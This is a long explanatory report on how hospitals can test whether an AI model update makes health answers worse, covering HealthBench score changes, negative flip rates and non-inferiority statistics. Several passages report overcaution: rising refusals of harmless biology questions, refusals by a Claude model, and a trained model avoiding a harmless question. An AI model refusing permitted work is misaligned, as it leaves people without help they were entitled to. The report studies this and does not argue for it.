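OpenAI correctly reported that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on HealthBench Professional, but most of that gain made up for an earlier drop, since GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant.

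OpenAI gave no margin of error for any of these health scores. In the same card, it marked statistically significant changes in its disallowed content tests using McNemar's test, which compares two models prompt by prompt. Without a similar test for HealthBench Professional, a difference of 0.8 could easily be chance. The total fall of 4.7 is harder to dismiss, especially since the score fell at both steps. OpenAI also had no commercial reason to publish a decline in its own product, which makes the result more believable than a gain of the same size.

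### Two answer lengths for one model name

The March and May cards give different average lengths for GPT-5.3 Instant's HealthBench replies. The March card reports 2,140 characters, slightly more than for GPT-5.2 Instant. The May card reports 1,724, about a fifth fewer than in March. The average for GPT-5.2 Instant hardly changed, from 2,101 to 2,145.

OpenAI may have revised GPT-5.3 Instant between the March and May tests and kept the name. The March results came from the version that OpenAI shipped on February 26, whereas the May comparison used the latest version of each older model. OpenAI warned in May that it had updated its implementation of HealthBench and recomputed older scores, so the numbers might not match earlier cards. But it would be odd for that update to shorten one model's replies by 19% and barely change the length of another's.

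If so, some of the loss on HealthBench Professional may have come from the revision rather than the March launch. The raw HealthBench scores are consistent with this, since GPT-5.3 Instant trailed GPT-5.2 Instant by 1.3 points in March and by 3.6 in May. The length adjustment reduces the May gap to 1.0. A hospital that tested the model in early March and was still using it in May could have received noticeably shorter answers from what looked like the same product.

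### Why the cause is unknown

The attempt to cut caveats is an obvious possible cause. The controlled experiments showed that safety training can reduce other abilities, and training for a smoother tone might too. A model that learns to answer directly may also learn to ask fewer questions first, which would fit the 10-point loss on asking before a referral.

Other results fit this explanation badly. The score for hedging in cases of real uncertainty rose by 4 points, although cutting caveats might be expected to lower it. The model also became better at asking for missing information in general, so any loss of that habit was confined to referrals. The decline on HealthBench Professional began with GPT-5.2 Instant, the model whose caution users had complained about, so an effort to cut caveats that started with its successor cannot explain the initial drop.

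Shorter answers explain part of the drop in the second step. GPT-5.3 Instant's replies to clinicians' questions were 587 characters shorter than its predecessor's, which by OpenAI's formula accounts for 1.7 of the 4.5 points lost in the raw score. OpenAI has not said what caused the other 2.8 points of the drop, and only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of the new tone.

### From recovery to a large gain

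OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compared answers from successive models with those of physicians, who answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. The panel also found fewer failures to seek context, tailor advice to local health care and notice signs that a patient needed referral.

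Those are close to the behaviours that had declined in March, so the panel's ratings suggest that OpenAI repaired them. The May card has no breakdown by behaviour with which to check this. The Consensus score it reports was almost unchanged, at 94.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 94.7 for GPT-5.5 Instant. That is compatible with a full repair, since the March losses had barely moved the total.

On August 6, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional scores of 54.0 for Sol and 44.1 for Luna, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Both models also improved on HealthBench, HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus. Response length had little effect on the gains, since Sol's replies to clinicians' questions were only 119 characters longer than its predecessor's.

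Sol's gain of 15.6 points is more than three times the earlier decline, but OpenAI may have measured it from too low a starting point. Sol replaced a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI used as the baseline for its safety tests, but the health table repeats the May scores exactly. OpenAI wrote in June that GPT-5.5 Instant was comparable to its frontier "Thinking" models on its most challenging health tests. That seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5 Instant's May score of 38.4, since the full GPT-5.5 scores 51.8. If the June update had already closed some of that gap, users gained less in August than the table implies.

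The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers more than one model. OpenAI kept a July version for developers and for its coding and work products, and gave ChatGPT the August version. The developer version scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, 6.5 points above the ChatGPT version. Different weights may not fully explain the gap. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported each model's best score at any reasoning effort, whereas many people use ChatGPT at a low setting. A published score is a poor guide for a hospital unless it comes from the version, interface and effort setting that staff will use.

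GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 64.7. The launch announcement gave the score as 63.4, but OpenAI corrected the system card on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration in its health tests. The 1.3-point difference matches the drop in the HealthBench score after the March update. A misconfigured test can therefore shift a score by as much as the regression a tester is looking for, even when the test's designer runs it.

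By this time the original HealthBench had become less useful. OpenAI believes the strongest models are approaching its noise ceiling, where the remaining differences in score mostly reflect imperfections in the test. Five models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra scored between 55.8 and 58.3 on it, while their scores on HealthBench Professional ranged from 51.8 to 64.7. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional and says that gains on this version have been much better at predicting gains on other tests that the company keeps separate.

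When scores are near a ceiling, a test can't show much improvement, but it can still reveal a loss if the developer publishes results by behaviour. OpenAI published these results in March but not in the May, August or September cards. It did add a more specialised test with its October releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists MentalHealthBench alongside HealthBench.

### Other developers' models

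OpenAI also ran HealthBench Professional on its competitors' models. In the results it published with GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 and the later Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, which is 2.8 points lower. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1, but the results included no earlier Gemini model for comparison.

Fable 5.1 was clearly stronger on many other tasks. Its score rose from 17.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and from 44.5% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. A hospital choosing by general ability would have upgraded and might have gotten slightly worse answers to clinicians' questions.

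The comparison is complicated because OpenAI replaced Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 56.4 on the whole test. If Fable 5.1 was as good as Fable 5, and Opus 5 scored its usual average on the questions it took over, Opus 5 would have had to answer about 62% of the test to pull the score down to 58.1. So many refusals seem unlikely, though fewer could have the same effect if Opus 5 answered those questions badly. The substitution could also hide a regression, because a doctor using Fable 5.1 alone would see the refusal and not the replacement answer.

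The grader was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which is a good reason for caution about how the two companies rank. Possible grader bias is a weaker objection to the drop in scores between two Claude models, because any bias against Claude's style should affect both unless that style changed.

Losses between releases are unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's HealthBench, since the study of cancer treatment decisions did not use it and still found a loss between two Gemini models.

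### Losses that HealthBench does not cover

The system cards also report some health-related behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI tests how its models respond to people at risk of self-harm by having a simulated user try to draw out an unsafe reply over a long conversation. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

GPT-5.2 Instant complied in 97.6% of messages on this test, GPT-5.3 Instant in 92.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant in 91.3%, so the share of messages that broke the policies rose from 2.4% to 8.7% over two updates. In August, OpenAI found a further, statistically significant decline on the self-harm test between the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same release that gained 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra then improved on Sol.

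Over-refusal can also worsen between releases. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 3.6% of harmless biology questions, up from 1.1%, according to OpenAI. A laboratory upgrading from GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore see about three times as many of these refusals, while one upgrading from GPT-5.5 Thinking, which refused 8.3%, would see fewer.

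OpenAI designed the self-harm conversations to be difficult, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. When it tried GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol on live users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. Each time, it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In June, it reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months.

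These observations are reassuring about common problems, but they do not include patient outcomes, and a short trial can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose an update raised the number of harmful replies from 2 to 3 in every 100,000 health conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations with each version would probably contain no harmful replies. But more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each had one conversation, the update would cause about 2,300 more harmful replies a week.

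## Question-by-question comparison of old and new versions

To find the answers that an update made worse, a tester gives both versions the same questions, grades every answer and counts the negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. Most researchers who have done this studied general knowledge, mathematics, code or language tasks, not medicine. A hospital can use their methods, but its rate of negative flips may be quite different.

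### Two denominators

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways:

$$\text{rate}_{\text{all}}=\frac{\text{old right and new wrong}}{\text{all questions}}\qquad\text{rate}_{\text{old right}}=\frac{\text{old right and new wrong}}{\text{old right}}$$

The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy. The two are therefore close when the old version was nearly always right, and far apart when it was weak. This invented example has 1,000 questions on each subject:

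| Subject | Old version right | Negative flips | Share of all questions | Share of old right answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug interactions | 900 | 45 | 4.5% | 5% |
| Rare diseases | 300 | 30 | 3% | 10% |

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, divided the number of questions that only the new version got wrong by all questions, which measures how often hospital staff will meet a new error. Sheng and Lu divide the same number by the questions the old version got right, which measures the share of its correct answers that the update lost. Drug interactions look worse by the first rate and rare diseases by the second.

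Some papers don't make clear whether they report losses as a share of all cases or of the older model's correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements. But accuracy fell by 21 points, from about 58% to 37%, and losing 28% of 58% would account for only 16 points. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all cases, so the update reversed nearly half of the correct judgements. Similarly, the 6.7% loss from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is about 29% of what Llama 3 got right, because Llama 3 was right only 23% of the time. The 21.8% loss from switching from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 is about 57% of what Llama 3.1 got right.

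### Flips without an update

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same version can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A tester can measure this noise by running the old version twice and counting the negative flips between the two runs.

Many answers can change between runs of the same model, even without an update. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* tested GPT-3.5 on the same 335 questions five times, and the model's score stayed between 60% and 62%. But between the first two runs, 20 wrong answers became right while the total correct fell from 208 to 201, so 27 right answers (8% of all questions) must have become wrong.

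More recent models' answers also vary when a question is repeated. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 pairs of repeated answers to patients' respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically consistent in 94.0% of pairs and Grok 4.1's in 84.7%. Five of Grok's pairs contained contradictory recommendations.

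A hospital cannot rely on a noise rate measured on someone else's test. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice to 97.7% of questions in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty Access Examination*, but to only 70.0% in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*.

Subtracting the old version's noise from the flip rate between versions can hide losses. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*. The chance of a negative flip, where a correct answer is followed by a wrong one, is *p*(1 − *q*) between versions and *p*(1 − *p*) between two runs of the old version, so the difference is *p*(*p* − *q*). This difference is 0.36 for a question whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and −0.25 for one that rises from 50% to 100%, so averaging the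 two cancels most of the loss. The subtraction is safer within one type of question than across a whole test, and safest when the tester has run each question several times.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on two pairs of small open-weight models. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen3 did worse in law and better in physics, economics and psychology.

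Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using one run each with the randomness turned off. A quarter of the changes this comparison found were within the noise, and it missed 42% of the changes that ten runs showed to be reliable. A model can go from answering a question correctly in all ten runs to only six and still answer it correctly in a single run.

A difference of two answers in ten was enough to count as a reliable change, which is a low threshold. If both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone produces a gap at least that large about half the time. Some of the "reliable" changes are therefore probably noise, but the median change for Llama was five answers in ten, which chance would rarely produce.

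Guessing adds flips to multiple-choice tests. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many and subtract them:

$$\text{flips from guessing}=\frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\times(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

Here *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. The first factor estimates how often the old version guessed correctly, and the second is how often the new version is wrong. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on four-option questions, guessing should produce flips on 1.2% of them. Subtracting this from a measured rate of 7% leaves 5.8%. The formula assumes that the two versions guess independently. Related models may well make the same guess, in which case it subtracts too much.

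### Rates in real updates

For each of four tasks, Xie and colleagues twice trained BERT, an early language model, to sort text into categories. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values. Between the two versions, 2.3% to 4.2% of all answers flipped from right to wrong, though accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

They also replaced BERT with a larger version. On a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 points and 2.8% of answers flipped, eight times the gain. But changing the seed had flipped 2.3% of answers on the same task, so most of the flips may have come from retraining itself rather than from the larger model.

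An update can destroy one skill even when the overall rate is low. Xie and colleagues generated 500 test cases for each of several language skills, including recognising that replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change a sentence's meaning. The old model made no errors on the synonym cases, while the larger new model failed 77% of them on average over five training runs. The results varied widely between runs because a model tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases for a skill. A hospital could likewise write many variants of one task, such as converting a dose from milligrams to millilitres.

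In the study of relevance judgements, the loss from an update depended on the prompt. The models graded each document from 0 to 3, and only an exact match with the human grade counted as correct. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other made the model work through a list of questions first. The switch to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% with the direct prompt but only 11.5% with the list. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, however, the loss was 4.8% with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the list. A hospital therefore has to test an update with the prompt it uses.

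The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the regressions among Gemini Flash models and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one detail, which occurred in 31% of regressions. With the list, the reasoning was sound but the grade contradicted it in 18% of regressions. These shares are rough because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study, but a contradiction between reasoning and grade is easy to confirm by reading the answer.

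Updating another component can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* replaced a keyword search with trained retrieval components and looked at questions for which the new component no longer found a relevant passage. Depending on the component, 15% to 21% of the answers to these questions went from right to wrong, compared with 1% to 7% in control groups of the same size. Most of the other answers were already wrong before the change, so losing the passage did no harm.

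Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with their versions from before post-training on 12 public tests. After correcting for guessing, they found mostly low to moderate losses, with smaller losses in larger models. However, instruction tuning caused larger losses in factual and cultural knowledge than in other areas, which matters for a medical tool because it depends heavily on facts. Merging models did not reliably prevent losses, so a hospital that averages the weights from before and after training should check the result question by question.

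### Open-ended answers

A discharge summary cannot be marked simply right or wrong, so it needs a different measure. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) scores the old and new answers by their similarity to a reference answer and counts a negative flip whenever the new score is lower. This count treats a drop from 0.62 to 0.61 the same as a drop from 0.62 to 0.10, so the paper also reports the average size of the drops.

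Summaries of conversations were scored with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. This would be risky for medical records, because adding "not" to "the patient is on anticoagulants" barely changes the score but could lead to a dangerous decision. A clinical version of the method would need a score based on the facts a summary must contain.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which both versions are wrong in different ways. Users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For example, a nurse who knows that a tool always misreads one laboratory's units can correct for it, but she may not notice a new mistake in the same place.

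One way to reduce flips is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the new model. During training, the adapted model predicts each next word of known answers. When its prediction is correct, training moves its probabilities towards the new model's, and when it is wrong, towards the old model's. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips by up to 40% on a language-understanding test, so more than half remained even at best. The method also requires the weights of both versions, so only the developer or a hospital with an open-weight model could use it.

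Xie and colleagues had earlier trained a new BERT model partly to imitate the old one, which cut flips by about a third on average. Taking a majority vote among five new models cut flips by 56% when the models were the same size as the old one, but by only 21% when they were larger.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) study flips caused by preference training. They count a flip when a judge rates the trained model's answer below the one the same model gave before training. Unlike the alignment tax, these flips are losses on the task the training was supposed to improve. One example is the harmless question "What are the toughest questions in the world?", which the model answered before training and avoided afterwards.

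FlipGuard checks for such a decline during training. It compares the model in training with the starting model on each example, and adds a penalty only if the starting model did better. The penalty pulls the new model back towards the good answer. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with four sets of preference data. They used both the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

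With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FlipGuard cut the flip rate under DPO from 53.6% to 28.0% on a Chinese dataset about values and safety. Under reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, a general dataset, it cut the rate only from 26.5% to 24.1%. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, adding FlipGuard to DPO lowered the flip rate from 32.2% to 28.3%, but also lowered the share of answers that beat the original model's from 50.0% to 44.1%. Keeping a model close to its old behaviour can therefore prevent improvements as well as losses.

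These rates are much higher than those for exam questions because the judge only has to prefer the old answer, even if the new one is acceptable. The rates also vary by judge. For the same DPO model on UltraFeedback, the rate was 24.1% with Llama 3 as judge and 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo. A judge would also prefer some answers over others when both came from an unchanged model, so a hospital using this measure should first have its judge compare two sets of answers from the old version.

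### Predicting which answers will flip

If some warning sign reliably marked the flips, a hospital could have a pharmacist check only the few suspicious answers. Sheng and Lu looked for such a sign in six updates of open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. They tried the new model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and several measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities or internal state.

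Each signal's score was how often it ranked a random question that flipped as riskier than a random question that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of shifted probabilities more often helped with code and hard mathematics. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best single signal.

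On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when Sheng and Lu included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, but 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. If a tester already knows that the old answer was right, every wrong new answer is a flip, so low confidence, which is a fair sign of a wrong answer, is also a fair sign of a flip. Without that knowledge, low confidence also picks out the many questions that both versions get wrong.

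The old model's confidence has a similar weakness. Flips were concentrated among its less confident answers on MMLU-Pro, but much less so in code. The MMLU-Pro pattern reversed from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, with flips more common where the old model had been confident.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, an update of Google's Gemma on a coding test. It repaired 29.4% of the flips there and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of only three problems out of 164. In the other cases, reverting undid too many of the new model's improvements.

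A tester therefore still needs known correct answers and cannot rely on a confidence score to choose which cases to recheck. Many hospitals also could not calculate these scores, because most require access to the model's internal workings.

Comparing the two versions' answers reduces the grading needed for questions with one short answer, because a negative flip can occur only where the answers differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 90 gains and 70 losses, the versions would disagree on at least 160 questions and at most 270, depending on how often both were wrong but gave different answers. A pharmacist could find all 70 losses by checking only the disagreements. To calculate what share of the old version's right answers were lost, the hospital would also have to grade the answers on which the versions agree, or a sample of them. Free-text answers nearly always differ in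 wording, so someone must first decide whether they differ in meaning.

### When a better model makes a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, by Bansal and colleagues, examines how flips affect the people using a model. Its compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. This equals 1 minus the negative flip rate, if that rate is calculated only over questions the old model answered correctly.

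In the experiment described earlier, online workers decided whether boxes on a screen were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice from the system, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. At first, the system was wrong about one recognisable kind of box, such as blue squares. A worker who learned this could accept the other 80 answers in every 100 and earn $3.20.

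Suppose the updated system makes only 15 errors in 100, but 10 of them are on boxes it used to get right. A worker who keeps accepting the same 80 answers now gains $2.80 from the 70 correct ones and loses $1.60 on the 10 wrong ones. The total of $1.20 is less than half of what the worker earned before, even though the model is better overall. In the real experiment, workers recovered from such an update only as they learned the new pattern of errors.

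Bansal and colleagues also retrained simple models that predict in-hospital death, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. One model became clearly better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, yet kept only 40% of the old model's correct predictions. A small neural network kept 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these losses are probably larger than usual. Penalizing new errors during retraining reduced the losses, at first with little drop in accuracy.

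*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) adapted the idea to models that rank patients by risk. On hospital mortality records, its training method raised compatibility by 0.019 while maintaining the model's ability to distinguish patients by risk. The gain is small, and compatibility measures agreement between two models, not the decisions of doctors using them.

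The effect on teams probably carries over in part to clinicians. Clinicians who skip the full notes because they have an AI summary are relying on the tool as the workers did, and would miss errors in the parts they no longer check. But an experienced nurse may recognise an absurd dose however accurate the tool has been, whereas the workers could not develop expertise because the experiment assigned the correct labels at random.

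On the other hand, the workers found out after every box whether they had been right. A clinician may learn weeks later, or never, that a summary left out an allergy, so relearning where a tool fails could take far longer. A language model's errors are also harder to describe than "blue squares", so clinicians may have a vaguer idea of the old version's weaknesses. That would leave them less to unlearn but make a new weakness harder to notice. An experiment with clinicians using two versions of a language model could show which effect is stronger. Until then, a hospital that finds a cluster of flips should tell staff which kind of answer has become less reliable before they start using the new version.

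## The statistics of showing that an update is no worse

Suppose a hospital puts the same 1,000 questions to both versions of its model. The old version answers 800 correctly. The new version gets 60 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 that the old version missed, so it scores 790. Accuracy has fallen by 1 percentage point, but another 1,000 questions might have shown a fall of 3 points or a slight rise. The hospital has to decide whether this result is good enough to accept the update.

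### McNemar's test

In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two proportions measured on the same cases. It uses only the 110 questions whose marks changed, because the other 890 give no information about which version is better. If the two versions were equally accurate, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is

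$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-50)^2}{110}\approx0.91$$

If the two model versions were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 0.91 is unremarkable. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact form of the test that checks only for losses. Here, its p-value is the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 110 fair coin tosses, which is about 20%.

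Whether an update is worse depends more on the balance of losses and gains than on the number of changes. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of compressing the same Llama model on more than 25,000 questions. One method changed 8.7% of the marks and left accuracy unchanged. The other changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a drop that chance would produce in about 2 of every 100,000 tests. Rerunning the uncompressed model changed 1.3% of the marks, and running it on different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%.

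### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A result that is not significant may be compatible with a large loss as well as with none. Suppose the hospital had asked only 100 questions, and the new version lost 8 answers and gained 3. Accuracy would have fallen by 5 points, but the exact test would give a probability of 11%, which most people would not call significant. The true loss could be as large as 11 points. Smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference, so a rule that accepts every update without one favours the hospitals and vendors that test the least.

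*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how badly this rule can fail. In its example, an update loses 20 points when only 5 are tolerable, and the test is so small that its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 10 points. A tester who accepts the update unless the loss is significantly greater than 5 points will accept it 56% of the time, while one who requires evidence that the loss is within 5 points will accept it less than once in 1,000 times.

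According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's device regulator nevertheless requires a new review of software retrained on new data only if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. A maker with a small test set could therefore fail to detect a harmful change and release it without review.

### The non-inferiority test

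Drug trials use a test that reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a non-inferiority margin, which *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* defines as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable given the new treatment's other benefits, such as greater safety or lower cost. The tester then assumes that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and accepts it only if the data rule this out. If *d* is the true change in accuracy and *M* is the margin, the two hypotheses are

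$$H_0:\ d\le -M\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ d>-M$$

For the hospital's 1,000 questions, the estimated change and its standard error are

$$\hat d=\frac{c-b}{n}=-0.010\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx0.0105$$

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −3.1 to +1.1 points. With a margin of 2 points, the update passes only if the whole interval lies above −2. The interval extends below −2 but also includes 0, so the hospital has shown neither that the update is worse nor that it is acceptable. Using the lower end of this interval is a one-sided test at 2.5%, so an update whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

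Significance and non-inferiority can point in opposite directions, as these invented results show:

| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in points (95% interval) | Significant loss? | Within a 2-point margin? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | −1.0 (−3.1 to +1.1) | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 220 | 220 | 0.0 (−1.0 to +1.0) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 | 500 | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | Yes | Yes |
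| 1,000 | 90 | 40 | −5.0 (−7.2 to −2.8) | Yes | No |

The update tested on 10,000 questions is almost certainly worse than the old version, but by an amount the hospital had agreed to accept.

These intervals depend on pairing, which means giving both versions the same questions. If the scores of 80% and 79% came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points and the interval would run from −4.5 to +2.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the extra precision from pairing "free", because two models usually do badly on the same questions. A hospital that sees only a developer's published averages can't get this extra precision.

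### How many questions a test needs

If the update causes no true loss, the number of questions needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+z)^2\,p}{M^2}$$

Here *p* is the share of questions whose marks change, and *z* depends on the test's power, which is the chance that a harmless update passes. For 90% power, *z* is 1.28. With 11% of marks changing and a 2-point margin, the hospital needs about 2,900 questions. With only 1,000, a harmless update would fail about half the time.

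Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed to about 11,600. An update that truly loses 1 point needs almost as many questions to pass a 2-point margin, while one that gains a point needs about 1,300. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, but that figure comes from an example with a 3-point difference and 80% power.

Grading only the answers that differ, as described earlier, saves work here too. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) shows that the work falls roughly in line with the share of answers that differ. If very few answers differ, grading may be unnecessary, because an update that changes 1% of answers cannot lower accuracy by more than 1 percentage point.

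Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose marks never varied. Without those questions, the test still detected 86% to 89% of the changes that compression caused. Dropping them is reasonable when testing a compressed copy of the same model. It is risky when testing a new model, because the dropped questions include those the old version always answered correctly, and clinicians have learned to trust it on those.

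### Variable answers and related questions

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes, for this test,

$$n=\frac{(1.96+z)^2\left(\omega^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{K}\right)}{M^2}$$

*K* is the number of runs per version. Each σ² measures how much one version's mark varies across repeated answers to the same question, and ω² measures how much the lasting difference between the versions varies from question to question. Suppose two runs of either version differ on 6% of marks. Each σ² is then 0.03, which leaves 0.05 of the original 0.11 for ω². With five runs, the hospital needs about 1,630 questions instead of 2,900, but it must grade about 8,150 answers from each version. That is worthwhile if questions are scarce and grading takes little effort. The tester should average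 the five marks for each question before calculating the standard error, because running 1,000 questions five times is not equivalent to running 5,000 different questions.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists temperature settings among the ways to make answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose because it changes the model's behaviour. At zero temperature, a model may always give an answer that it normally gives 60% of the time. Miller's advice seems better for a hospital, since patients will get answers produced at the live product's temperature.

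Related questions also make a test less precise than it looks. If 1,000 questions come from 100 patients' records, one badly summarised record may produce ten wrong answers. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. For the hospital, a modest correlation of 0.1 between changes on the same record would widen the interval to about −3.8 to +1.8. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the non-inferiority test to grouped data.

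### Many subgroups at once

McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups in advance, such as age, sex and ethnicity, because an average can hide a loss in one of them. However, a hospital that tests 20 independent subgroups for a loss at the 5% significance level will get at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless updates. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, so each subgroup is tested at 0.25%, which makes false alarms rarer but real losses harder to detect.

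Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lost 2.2 points in one subgroup, where the limit was 2, and improved in all the others. With 32 subgroups of 512 questions each, a corrected search for significant harm accepted the update in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required non-inferiority in every subgroup accepted it in 2.6%. The loss barely exceeded the limit, and the excess would have harmed few patients, but the same search would miss many larger losses in smaller subgroups.

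The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of subgroups, because an update must pass in all of them. A harmful update has a loss greater than the margin in at least one subgroup, and its chance of passing there is at most 2.5%. The same requirement makes harmless updates more likely to be rejected. A harmless update with a 90% chance of passing in each of eight independent subgroups has only a 43% chance of passing in all of them. Raising that to 90% takes about 4,800 questions per subgroup with a 2-point margin, or 770 with a 5-point margin. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with real data, on recognising digits, the test was too small for any update to be approved.

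A hospital might therefore require non-inferiority in a few important subgroups and check the rest for large drops in accuracy, which can be detectable even in a small subgroup. In the earlier example of children's drug doses, the update lost 20 correct answers on 50 questions and gained none. If the two versions were equally accurate, the chance that all 20 changes would be losses is about one in a million, which is significant even after correction for hundreds of subgroups.

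### Errors by an automatic grader

Random grading mistakes make a loss in accuracy look smaller. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The measured change in accuracy will then be only 85% of the true change, so a true loss of 2.3 points will look like a loss of just under 2. This error would count against the new version in a test for improvement, but it helps a bad update pass a non-inferiority test.

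A grader may also treat the two versions differently. If both versions are 80% accurate, but the grader accepts 10% of the old version's wrong answers and 15% of the new version's, which are more fluent, the new version will score one percentage point higher despite being no more accurate. Adding questions will not help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

McKinney and colleagues suggest using several models as graders and having people review a sample of the outputs. In the hospital's test, clinicians could check all 110 changed marks without knowing which version produced each answer. They would also need to check some of the unchanged marks, because if the grader wrongly accepts a bad new answer, the mark can stay the same and the loss can go unnoticed.

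### Rare dangerous errors

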